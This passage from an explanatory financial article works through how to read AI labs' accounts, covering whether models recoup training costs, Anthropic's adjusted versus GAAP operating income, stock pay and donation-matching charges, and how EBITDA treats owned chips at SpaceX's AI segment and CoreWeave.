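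The researchers worked out the inference cost from the reported 33%, so the 30% is not independent evidence about OpenAI's margin. The comparison with development costs is new, but it depends on an arbitrary choice about which research belongs to GPT-5. The $5 billion omits all of OpenAI's work before April, including most of that on its earlier reasoning models. It also includes research that had nothing to do with GPT-5 or that will help later models. But even if only half of the $5 billion were attributable to GPT-5, the model's gross profit would not have covered that half.

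The result depends on how long a model sells. At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, but it had only four. With a higher gross margin of 70%, the same revenue would have earned back the $5 billion in just under five months.

Margins have risen, at least at Anthropic. Galileo Research cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% while its run-rate revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. This happened between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, after the period when GPT-5 was on sale.

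Anthropic's accounts also fit Amodei's argument better than GPT-5 does. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded all its spending on compute and infrastructure by $14.4 billion, about three and a half times the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training in 2025. Models trained during 2026 earned some of this money, so outsiders can't calculate the return on the 2025 models alone. Still, the 2025 models very probably earned back the cost of their training compute. Anthropic had a small operating loss for the period because its other costs slightly exceeded the $14.4 billion.

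### Whether a lab can skip the next model

Even if every model pays for itself, an investor who owns the whole company still has to pay for the next one, unless the lab can stop training new models.

A lab that skipped a generation of models would save the training cost and could keep selling its existing model. How long that would work depends on its rivals. Sevilla and colleagues judged that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the original GPT-5 within three months, and they compare leading models to infrastructure that wears out quickly. If customers leave as soon as a better model appears, training is a regular cost of keeping them.

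But a lab may not have to spend ten times as much on each new model. In Amodei's example, if the lab had repeated its $1 billion training run in 2025 instead of spending $10 billion, and had still kept its customers, it would have made $1 billion that year instead of losing $8 billion. The other $9 billion would then have been an investment in growth.

Whether a lab could be profitable depends mainly on how much training it needs to hold its position, and there is no reliable estimate of that. If rivals keep scaling up, a model of the same size as the last one probably won't be enough. But research carries over from one model to the next, business customers may be slow to switch, and a lab may keep an advantage in one field, as Anthropic has tried to do in coding. I would treat "each model pays for itself" as evidence that a lab's spending has produced something customers want, but only as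 weak evidence that the lab could be profitable whenever it chose.

### How the accounts treat training

Under GAAP, companies normally record research and development as an expense when they do the work, even if it leads to a product that sells for years. A lab that rents its compute therefore deducts the cost of a training run around the time it happens. The finished model doesn't appear on the balance sheet as an asset, although it may be the most valuable thing the lab has.

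Film studios, by contrast, record the cost of making a film as an asset and turn it into an expense gradually, as the film earns money. Amodei is in effect asking investors to think of models the same way. If labs followed these rules, the lab in his example would report a profit of $100 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025.

The stricter treatment is reasonable because much research fails and a lab can't know in advance how long a model will sell. International standards require companies to record development costs as an asset once they can show, among other things, that the product is feasible and will probably bring in money. But that is hard to show for a training run when the outcome is uncertain and the resulting model may be out of date within months.

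GAAP operating profit counts all training as an expense, so Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was a stronger result than any of the margins above. But a lab may still look more profitable in a quarter that falls between two large training runs.

Contracts for compute dampen this effect. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has mostly recorded the expense as the capacity became available, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Idle chips therefore cost it as much as busy ones. It increasingly leases equipment directly, which spreads the costs differently. Step 4 covers how this affects its profit figures.

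### What Anthropic's "compute efficiency" includes

Anthropic's filing includes a compute efficiency ratio, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. Tully gives it as 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, based on $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute spending.

The expense covers more than serving customers, as Sacra's *Anthropic* points out, so the ratio is stricter than a compute margin. For the invented lab, it would be 1,000 divided by the 700 spent on serving and training, or 1.43. That lab had an operating loss, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that a company is profitable. The ratio has to be high enough to cover salaries and all other expenses.

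The half-year total of $8.945 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), makes it possible to work out the first quarter as well:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billions) | Compute efficiency | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | 72 cents |
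| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 48 cents |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | 58 cents |

Compute spending per dollar of revenue doesn't show gross margin if it includes training. Anthropic's May forecast was 56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, down from 71 cents in the first quarter, and TensorFeed (2026) called this a 15-point rise in gross margin. That reading implies a gross margin of 44%, but the 56 cents includes training, so the margin on serving customers must have been higher. The ratio could also have fallen because revenue grew faster than research spending, with no change in the cost of answering a request.

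The fall to 1.72 in the third quarter is similarly ambiguous. The $5.0 billion of costlier short-term compute made up about half of that quarter's total, but Anthropic hasn't said how large the premium was. If it was about 50%, and if Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter, the premium alone would explain the fall. Price cuts also contributed. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates they lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which would account for about 0.06 of the 0.36 drop.

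Reported margins for Anthropic vary widely, and most of them probably measure different things. Epoch AI uses a reported gross margin of 40% for 2025, Dina reported 80% in September 2026, and Palazzolo's newsletter is titled *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before comparing any of these figures with another, a reader should check which compute costs it deducts.

Strauss and O'Reilly object that the filing doesn't report how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They point out that the SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report output, average prices and average production costs. Similar numbers from AI labs would let investors tell whether a margin rose because serving became cheaper or because prices went up.

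### Sales through cloud companies

Labs that sell the same thing can also report different revenue. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. As explained in Step 1, a lab records such a sale gross (the full price) or net (what it keeps), depending on who controls the service.

Signs of control include being responsible for delivering the service, bearing the risk of unsold capacity and setting the price. These signs can conflict when a cloud company hosts the model and bills the customer, so two labs with slightly different contracts may receive different accounting treatment.

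Suppose a customer buys $100 of access through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the lab spends $30 on the compute that serves the customer.

| Treatment | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, with the cloud company's $20 in cost of revenue | $100 | $50 | 50% | $50 |
| Gross, with the $20 in sales and marketing | $100 | $70 | 70% | $50 |
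| Net | $80 | $50 | 62.5% | $50 |

The lab keeps the same $50 in every case, but the choice affects comparisons of size and growth. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that Anthropic records sales gross, which inflates its revenue relative to labs that record them net.

If Anthropic had recorded revenue net, the 6% to 10% cut that Axios' source estimated would have reduced its second-quarter revenue from $11.6 billion to between $10.4 billion and $10.9 billion. The operating profit of $974 million would have been about 9% of revenue instead of 8.4%, but compute efficiency would have fallen from 2.08 to about 1.9, assuming that the cloud companies' fees are not part of the compute expense.

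These conversions are rough because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud company or how much it pays each of them. All three also supply some of its compute.

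## Step 3: put back the costs that an adjusted operating profit leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating income leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter of 2026 these came to about $3.0 billion, enough to make the difference between a reported profit and a reported loss. The third step is to find the excluded costs, deduct them, and decide whether the company had a good reason to leave out each one.

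### Anthropic's first three quarters, line by line

The table starts with revenue, subtracts the costs Anthropic includes in its adjusted figure, then subtracts the two it leaves out. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3,390 | −5,555 | −9,863 | −18,808 |
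| Other costs, such as cash salaries and marketing | −1,956 | −3,765 | −4,630 | −10,351 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | −615 | 2,235 | 2,463 | 4,083 |
| Adjusted margin | −13% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Stock pay and non-cash donations | −1,052 | −1,261 | −3,030 | −5,343 |
| **GAAP operating income** | −1,667 | 974 | −567 | −1,260 |
| GAAP margin | −35% | 8% | −3% | −4% |

The adjusted profits for the second and third quarters come from *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. The first-quarter column comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year. Tully gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the half-year, which implies an adjusted loss of about $615 million in the first quarter. That matches the −13% margin that Nolan reports from the filing. The compute figures for the first two quarters could be off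 by perhaps $15 million either way because they depend on a rounded ratio.

The third-quarter reconciliation runs in the opposite direction, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives both items:

- GAAP operating loss: −567
- Add back stock-based compensation: +1,070
- Add back non-cash charitable contributions: +1,960
- Adjusted operating income: 2,463

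In the second quarter, the two items total 1,261, and adding them back raises GAAP profit from 974 to 2,235. In the first quarter, they total 1,052, and adding them back reduces the GAAP loss from 1,667 to 615.

The excluded costs don't move in line with revenue. They were 22% of revenue in the first quarter, 11% in the second and 18% in the third. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's adjusted profit rose by $228 million, but the excluded costs rose by $1,769 million, so its GAAP result got worse by $1,541 million.

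### Why the third quarter showed a loss

The two causes that Anthropic gave for the loss, $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of donation matching, need different handling.

The $5.0 billion is the whole price of the short-term computing capacity Anthropic bought when demand exceeded what it had booked in advance. Anthropic paid extra because it bought at short notice, and only that extra is a cost of bad timing. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, calls the $5.0 billion a "charge", which suggests a one-time loss, but Anthropic would have had to pay something for the capacity under any contract.

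The premium for short-term compute is undisclosed, but we can calculate its effect at different sizes. If short-term compute cost 13% more than long-term compute, the same capacity at long-term prices would have cost about $4.4 billion, and the $567 million operating loss would have disappeared. At a premium of about 20%, the saving would have been a little over $800 million, enough to keep the adjusted margin at 19%. At 50%, Anthropic would have had a GAAP operating profit of about $1.1 billion, even after the donation charge. In the amended filing, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more", so a premium below 13% is unlikely.

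So either the premium or the donation charge alone was probably enough to turn a small profit into a loss. The comparison with the second quarter is less favorable to Anthropic's account. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, compute costs by $4.3 billion and the other costs in the adjusted figure by $0.9 billion. More expensive compute used up most of the growth in revenue, but the adjusted profit still rose slightly. The excluded costs pushed the GAAP result below zero.

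Anthropic counted the premium it pays for short-term capacity as a cost in its adjusted profit. It could have tried to exclude the premium as exceptional, since it expects long-term contracts (Step 7) to replace the expensive capacity. Including it makes the adjusted figure more useful, and the fall in the margin from 19% to 15% is a real deterioration that the adjustments don't hide.

### The adjusted figure does include training

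Before the filing, some commentators said Anthropic's adjusted profit left out the cost of training its models. If that were true, the measure would be little better than a compute margin.

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is calculated after subtracting training costs. The filing's definition excludes only stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and those two items account for the entire $3,030 million difference between the third-quarter loss and the adjusted profit. If Anthropic had also excluded training, and training were only a third of its compute and infrastructure spending, the adjusted profit would have been about $5.8 billion, or 34% of revenue, instead of $2.5 billion.

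The confusion probably came from Dina's September article, which gave the 80% margin without training alongside news of the expected adjusted profit.

### How stock pay becomes an expense

Under GAAP, a company that pays staff in shares normally values the award on the grant date, then spreads that value over the vesting period, which is the time the employee has to work to earn the award.

The most common award at large technology companies is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a promise to deliver a share once the employee has worked long enough. Suppose a lab promises an engineer 4,000 shares over four years when each share is worth $25. The award is worth $100,000, and the lab records $25,000 of expense a year, or $6,250 a quarter. The total expense stays at $100,000 even if the share price rises to $100, which would make the shares worth $400,000, or falls to $5.

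Stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, are harder to value. The company uses a formula whose inputs include the current share price, how much that price is likely to fluctuate and how long employees will probably wait before buying. A private company has no market price for its shares, so it normally relies on an appraiser's estimate.

Because a stock award's value is fixed when it is granted, a fast-growing company's stock expense lags behind what its shareholders give up. According to Sacra, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Newly issued shares account for some of that increase, but a share that Anthropic promised an employee in February was probably worth more than three times as much by November. Anthropic will keep expensing that share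 at its February value until the award vests.

Some private companies also require a listing or sale before employees receive their shares. This spares employees a tax bill on shares they can't sell. It also delays the expense, because accountants don't treat a listing as probable until it happens. The company records none of the expense while it is private, then on listing records the expense for all the work employees have already done.

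If the engineer's award had this condition and the lab went public after two years, the lab would record $50,000 on that day and $6,250 a quarter afterwards. Uber went public in May 2019 and recorded $3.9 billion of stock pay that quarter, mostly because its awards had a similar condition.

Anthropic listed on November 19, so a charge of this kind would fall in its fourth quarter, which ends on December 31. Before it listed, Anthropic was already recording more than $1 billion of stock pay a quarter, so at least some of its awards didn't depend on a listing. But EconoTimes also reports that, as of September 30, Anthropic had not yet recorded $32.3 billion of expense for RSUs it had promised.

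At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need more than seven years to record the $32.3 billion, much longer than employees usually wait for their shares. Either it granted many of the awards recently, at high prices, and has recorded little of the expense so far, or some of them depended on the listing. If the awards are recent, the expense should rise steadily, and spreading it evenly over four years would give about $2 billion a quarter before any new awards. If some depended on the listing, Anthropic will record part of the $32.3 billion at once and could report a very large GAAP operating loss for the fourth quarter.

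Neither would change the adjusted operating profit. Readers who compare Anthropic's third and fourth quarters should check the stock-pay line in the reconciliation before interpreting a change in the GAAP result.

### The case for excluding stock pay, and the reply

The main argument for excluding stock pay is that no cash leaves the company. Stock pay can give a lab a GAAP operating loss without using up its cash, so a lender judging whether the lab can make its next payment has reason to leave stock pay out.

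A second argument for excluding stock pay is that the size and timing of the expense can be arbitrary. Two identical companies will report different costs if one granted its shares just before a jump in price and the other just after. A charge triggered by a listing puts several years of pay into one quarter, so excluding it makes that quarter easier to compare with others. The argument is weaker for ordinary RSUs than companies sometimes imply, because their accounting value is fixed at the grant date and the expense is spread evenly.

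Stock is part of what employees are paid, so it should be counted as a cost. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so its $1.07 billion of stock pay works out at about $200,000 per employee for a single quarter. Few of them would stay if Anthropic withdrew the shares without replacing them. Employees can also sell their shares, and did so before the listing. Sacra reports that in February Anthropic launched an offer that let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares.

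Existing owners bear the cost of paying staff in shares because each new share reduces their portion of the company. If a company issues shares to staff equal to 2% of its total every year, an owner who starts with 1% and buys no more will hold about 0.91% after five years. The company's profit has to grow by about 10% over those five years to keep the dollar value of this owner's portion of it the same.

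Stock pay can also use cash. When an employee's shares vest, many companies hold back some of them and pay the income tax on the vested shares in cash. Others buy back shares to offset the dilution. Both payments appear in the financing section of the cash flow statement, so operating measures don't include them.

A better argument for excluding stock compensation covers only some of the expense. Investors often value a company per share, dividing its total value by a "fully diluted" share count that already includes the shares promised to employees. If they also deduct the future expense of those awards, they count the dilution twice. The argument doesn't cover the awards a company will make next year, because those shares aren't in today's count, and a growing lab will keep making new awards.

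A comparison of a lab's revenue with its costs should count stock pay as a cost. Subtracting stock pay from Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter profit reduces it from $2.46 billion to $1.39 billion.

### Whether donation matching is a one-time cost

Donation matching is a less familiar adjustment. Anthropic's employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company then gives three shares of its own for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part.

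The charge is non-cash because Anthropic pays in shares, but the shares have value and issuing them dilutes the existing owners. When Anthropic showed the expense to prospective investors before the IPO, Weinberg described it as a cost to shareholders in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

The strongest reason to treat the donation-matching expense as temporary is the difference in matching rates. If only people who joined early get the three-for-one match, the largest charges should end once they have made their donations. Matching also differs from salaries and compute because Anthropic could close the program to future pledges and keep selling the same models. It might lose some staff, since a generous match is partly a benefit of working there that grows with length of service.

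The size of the outstanding pledges suggests the opposite. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion of matching shares at $95 a share. That would be about 560 million shares, or 3% of the company's fully diluted total in June.

The estimate doesn't separate matches that Anthropic has already expensed from those still to come. Anthropic can't have expensed more than $4.3 billion of matches in the first nine months of 2026, because the excluded costs totaled $5.3 billion and at least $1.07 billion of that was stock pay. It may have expensed other matches in earlier years, when the shares were worth far less. Even so, billions of dollars of charges probably remain.

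The timing of these donation charges depends on the terms of the plan. Under GAAP, a company records a donation when it makes it or promises it unconditionally. If the promise depends on a condition, such as an employee handing over shares, the company records the expense when the condition is met. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the charges could be concentrated around then. They could also be larger if the share price rises in the meantime, because a conditional gift of shares, unlike an RSU, usually isn't valued until the condition is met.

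Anthropic probably couldn't call the charge non-recurring under the SEC rule described in Step 1. Anthropic calls it "non-cash", which doesn't address whether the charge will recur.

Further donations may come through a new fund. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund, with another 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The first contribution was 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, or 30 times Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter.

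The transfer itself probably won't appear as a $74 billion expense. Anthropic owns the fund outright, and consolidated accounts, which treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one business, normally leave out transfers between them. The cost should appear when the fund gives something to an outsider, and Anthropic hasn't announced a timetable for that. If the fund gives away shares, adjusted profit will presumably exclude the expense, but if it sells shares and donates the cash, the current definition would count the donation, which would lower adjusted profit.

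The seven cofounders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares aren't a cost to the company, because the founders own those shares.

### The third quarter under four treatments

A reader who accepts one of Anthropic's two exclusions doesn't have to accept the other. The choice has a large effect on the third quarter:

| Treatment | Operating result ($ millions) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct both costs (GAAP) | −567 | −3% |
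| Leave out stock pay only | 503 | 3% |
| Leave out donations only | 1,393 | 8% |
| Leave out both (Anthropic's adjusted figure) | 2,463 | 15% |

None of the four margins matches the one that circulated before the amended filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted margin on revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies a profit of about $1.85 billion. Removing only one of the two costs gives 3% or 8%, so the choice of which to remove can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the 11% was preliminary, and that profit changed by about $600 million and revenue by less than $200 million when Anthropic closed its books.

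The third row is the most useful for judging the business, because it includes the pay that Anthropic must keep offering and excludes a charge that depends on when employees give to charity. On that basis, the margin was 8.2% in the third quarter. In the second quarter it was at least 8.4%, the GAAP margin, and higher if that quarter included any donation charges. So even without the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin did not improve in the third quarter, and it probably fell.

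## Step 4: see what EBITDA omits when a lab owns its machines

Anthropic's adjusted profit deducts almost all of its compute costs, because so far it has rented nearly all of its compute. A lab that buys its own chips records their cost as depreciation, which EBITDA leaves out. Two labs with the same chips, customers and costs can therefore report very different EBITDA if one rents its chips and the other owns them.

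### Where the measure came from

In the 1970s John Malone, who ran the US cable television company TCI, urged lenders and investors to judge the company by its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). TCI borrowed heavily to lay cable, so interest and depreciation left it with little net income, even though subscribers paid every month and the cable would work for decades. In the 1980s buyout firms and their banks began using EBITDA to estimate how much debt a company could carry.

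Lenders still use EBITDA that way. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, took out a $20 billion loan in March 2026. Under the loan's terms, SpaceX's debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, may not exceed 3.75 times its EBITDA, according to its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. At the end of March it owed $29.1 billion and held $15.9 billion in cash, and its adjusted EBITDA for the previous twelve months was about $6.0 billion. The ratio was therefore roughly 2.6, though the loan contract defines EBITDA in its own way.

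A lender mainly wants to know whether the borrower can pay the interest over the next few years. Depreciation matters less for that, because the borrower has already paid for the machines. But EBITDA works as a measure of profit only for a company that can go a long time without replacing its equipment. Cable lasts for decades, while AI chips may be out of date in a few years.

EBITDA also gives companies a reason to move costs out of operating expenses. In 2002 the US phone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs, mostly fees for using other companies' networks, as capital expenditure. The fraud raised its EBITDA by the full $3.8 billion. A lab can legally raise its EBITDA in a similar way by buying chips instead of renting them.

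### The same capacity, rented and bought

Suppose two labs each have revenue of $300 million a quarter and pay $150 million a quarter for staff, power and other cash costs. One rents its computing capacity for $100 million a quarter. The other buys the same capacity for $1.6 billion and writes it off over four years, at $100 million a quarter. The last column shows the buyer's figures if it assumes the chips will last six years.

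| $ millions per quarter | Rents | Buys, four-year life | Buys, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Staff, power and other cash costs | −150 | −150 | −150 |
| Rent | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −100 | −67 |
| **Operating profit** | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| **EBITDA** | 50 | 150 | 150 |

If the chips are depreciated over four years, the two labs have the same operating profit, but the buyer's EBITDA is $100 million higher every quarter. Over those four years the difference adds up to $1.6 billion, the amount the buyer paid for the chips.

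The example is simplified, because rent normally includes the owner's financing costs and profit. Capacity that rents for $100 million a quarter would usually cost less than $1.6 billion to buy, so the buyer's operating profit would be somewhat higher than the renter's. But if the buyer borrowed the $1.6 billion at 8% a year, it would pay $32 million of interest in the first quarter, which EBITDA also omits.

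Assuming a six-year life cuts depreciation to about $67 million a quarter and raises operating profit by $33 million, with no change in the chips or the customers. That assumption is correct if the chips last six years. If they are worthless after four, the lab must write off the remaining $533 million at once. This equals the amount by which it overstated operating profit over the previous sixteen quarters.

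Such a write-off is called an impairment. Companies usually exclude impairments from adjusted EBITDA, as SpaceX does. Under that definition, none of the $1.6 billion would reduce the lab's adjusted EBITDA, however wrong its estimate was.

### How long AI chips last

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused large technology companies of understating depreciation. He argued that they were depreciating chips over more years than a two- to three-year product cycle justified. He estimated the understatement at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

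Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. It added that chips it had released in 2020 were still in heavy use. Both sides had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and customers would pay Nvidia less for chips they expected to last only three years.

Buyers don't agree on how long the machines last either. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month, Meta raised its figure to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Among companies that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave has used six years and Nebius four.

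Part of the disagreement is about what "lasting" means. A chip may still run after six years but do so little work for its electricity that the owner would do better to use the power for a newer one. Lower-value work, such as answering simple requests, can extend a chip's useful life, and so can a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was paying well above its long-term rates for short-term capacity, and in such a market owners can rent out even old chips. This is evidence against a two- or three-year life, at least for now, but much weaker evidence about 2031, when chips bought today would reach the end of a five-year life and supply may have caught up.

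### Leases that count and leases that don't

Labs often get their compute through long contracts that fall between renting and buying. Under US accounting rules, a contract is a lease only if the customer controls the use of particular machines. Otherwise the lab is buying a service, and the fees it pays are an operating expense that reduces EBITDA.

Leases longer than a year are either operating leases or finance leases. A finance lease is close to a purchase. For example, the lab may own the machines when the lease ends, or the lease may cover most of their remaining life. Companies commonly take "most" to mean 75% or more.

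The cost of an operating lease is an operating expense, usually the same amount each quarter, so it reduces EBITDA. With a finance lease, the lab records an asset and a debt, as though it had borrowed money to buy the machines. The cost of the lease is then amortization of the asset and interest on the debt, and EBITDA leaves out both.

Suppose the renter in the example signs a four-year contract at $100 million a quarter, and it counts as a finance lease under accounting rules. At an interest rate of 8%, the sixteen payments are worth about $1.36 billion today. The lab records that amount as an asset and writes it off at about $85 million a quarter. Interest starts at $27 million a quarter and falls to about $2 million by the last quarter.

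Under this lease, the lab still pays $100 million a quarter, but its operating profit rises from $50 million to $65 million because interest is deducted after operating profit. Its EBITDA rises from $50 million to $150 million.

IFRS treats nearly all leases longer than a year like finance leases. A lab that reports under IFRS therefore tends to show higher EBITDA than a US lab with identical contracts.

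### SpaceX's AI segment

In early 2026, SpaceX merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12. The company reports its AI business as a separate segment. That segment includes X's advertising and the computing capacity SpaceX rents to others, including Anthropic.

Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX owns most of its machines. At the end of June it had $65.7 billion of property, plant and equipment, including its rockets and satellites, and only $1.1 billion of assets under finance leases. The second-quarter figures come from the results SpaceX (2026) published in August, and the earlier ones from its prospectus.

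| AI segment, $ millions | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,201 | 818 | 2,561 |
| **Operating loss** | −6,355 | −2,469 | −1,257 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | 3,568 | 1,493 | 1,885 |
| Add back stock pay | 1,063 | 378 | 516 |
| Add back restructuring | 487 | −11 | 2 |
| **Segment adjusted EBITDA** | −1,237 | −609 | 1,146 |
| Capital expenditure | 12,727 | 7,723 | 15,828 |

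In the second quarter, the segment's adjusted EBITDA was $2.4 billion higher than its operating result, and depreciation and amortization made up 78% of the difference. If SpaceX had adjusted only for stock pay and restructuring, the segment would have lost $739 million. That loss is the figure most comparable to Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which was $2.2 billion in the same quarter.

The segment's new contracts to rent out computing capacity added $1.6 billion of revenue, and its operating loss shrank by $1.2 billion, or roughly half. Adjusted EBITDA improved more, by $1.8 billion, mainly because the cost of new machines went into depreciation, which EBITDA excludes.

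SiliconANGLE (2026) reported both the operating loss and the positive adjusted EBITDA. The prospectus shows that the segment's adjusted EBITDA was also positive in 2023, at $1.2 billion, and in 2024, at $347 million, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the new contracts had made it positive "for the first time". In those years almost all of the segment's revenue came from X, and its research spending was still small, at $186 million in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024.

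Research spending rose by $3.9 billion in 2025, to $5.1 billion. Depreciation on chips accounted for $1.7 billion of the rise, infrastructure and cloud computing for $1.4 billion, and staff and overheads for the rest. Adjusted EBITDA deducts the infrastructure and cloud costs but not the depreciation on owned chips, although SpaceX incurred both to develop its models.

Some of what adjusted EBITDA leaves out is not a cost of running AI models. In 2023 the segment had an operating loss of $4.0 billion, of which $3.8 billion came from writing down the value of the Twitter brand after the network changed its name to X. Excluding that write-down gives a fairer picture of the business.

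The segment's capital expenditure in the second quarter was more than eight times its depreciation and amortization. Depreciation will rise, because a company starts depreciating a machine only when it is ready for use. One way to allow for this is to subtract capital expenditure from adjusted EBITDA, which gives a deficit of about $14 billion for 2025. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the same figure for the free cash flow loss, a cash measure that Step 6 covers. But this method overcorrects for a fast-growing company, because it subtracts the full price of machines in one year although they will earn money for several.

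SpaceX's AI segment had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion and capital expenditure of $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment probably came close to breaking even on operating profit. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports a company-wide operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from satellite internet. This leaves about $420 million for rockets and AI together. EconoTimes also reports that the AI segment's costs rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, which suggests total costs of about $7.4 billion.

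SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI came to $52.7 billion from January 2025 to September 2026. If it wrote off that amount over six years, depreciation would be about $2.2 billion a quarter. Over four years, it would be $3.3 billion. The real difference is smaller than $1.1 billion because some of the money went on buildings and power equipment, which last longer than chips. But even half that difference would be enough to turn a quarter near break-even into a clear profit or loss. Adjusted EBITDA would be the same whichever period SpaceX used, because it excludes depreciation.

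Long contracts could reduce the uncertainty by guaranteeing that a customer will pay for the machines for most of their life. Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month runs through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026). But SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of sales as non-cancellable across all the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, about eleven months of Anthropic's full fee. If that total includes Anthropic's contract, one of the parties can end the contract long before 2029, so it gives little assurance that the chips will still be earning money in their fourth or fifth year.

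Anthropic pays SpaceX to use its chips. One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). Anthropic's payments reduce its own EBITDA and raise SpaceX's. SpaceX's largest cost in providing the service is probably depreciation, which its adjusted EBITDA leaves out. The two companies' combined adjusted EBITDA would therefore omit the price of the chips.

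### CoreWeave, where interest takes the profit

CoreWeave buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them to labs and technology companies. In 2024, the last full year before it listed, it had revenue of $1.9 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $1.2 billion, a margin of 64%. Depreciation and amortization of $863 million and a small amount of stock pay reduced adjusted EBITDA to an operating profit of $324 million. Interest was $361 million, more than the operating profit.

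CoreWeave's net loss that year was $863 million, but most of it came from the kind of fair-value change that Step 5 covers. The third quarter of 2025 is a cleaner example. CoreWeave had adjusted EBITDA of $838 million, operating profit of $52 million, interest of $311 million and a net loss of $110 million.

A company like this has to pay for chips before it can rent them out, so interest is a normal cost of doing business. A high EBITDA margin shows that customers pay much more than the cost of power and staff, but not whether they pay enough to cover the chips and the loans.

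The assumed life of the chips also affects operating profit but not EBITDA. If all of CoreWeave's depreciation and amortization in 2024 had been on equipment with a six-year life, a four-year life would have added about $430 million of expense and turned its operating profit into a loss of about $100 million. Its adjusted EBITDA would still have been $1.2 billion.

### Anthropic's move to owning chips

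Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about 3% of its revenue. Writing that off over five years would add $24 million a quarter to its expenses, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Adding depreciation back to operating profit has therefore made little difference so far. Anthropic's main measure, adjusted operating income, deducts depreciation anyway.

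This will change as Anthropic owns more of its equipment. Tully reports that Anthropic is moving to a "hybrid" approach, in which it sometimes buys the chips and pays to equip data centers that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost.

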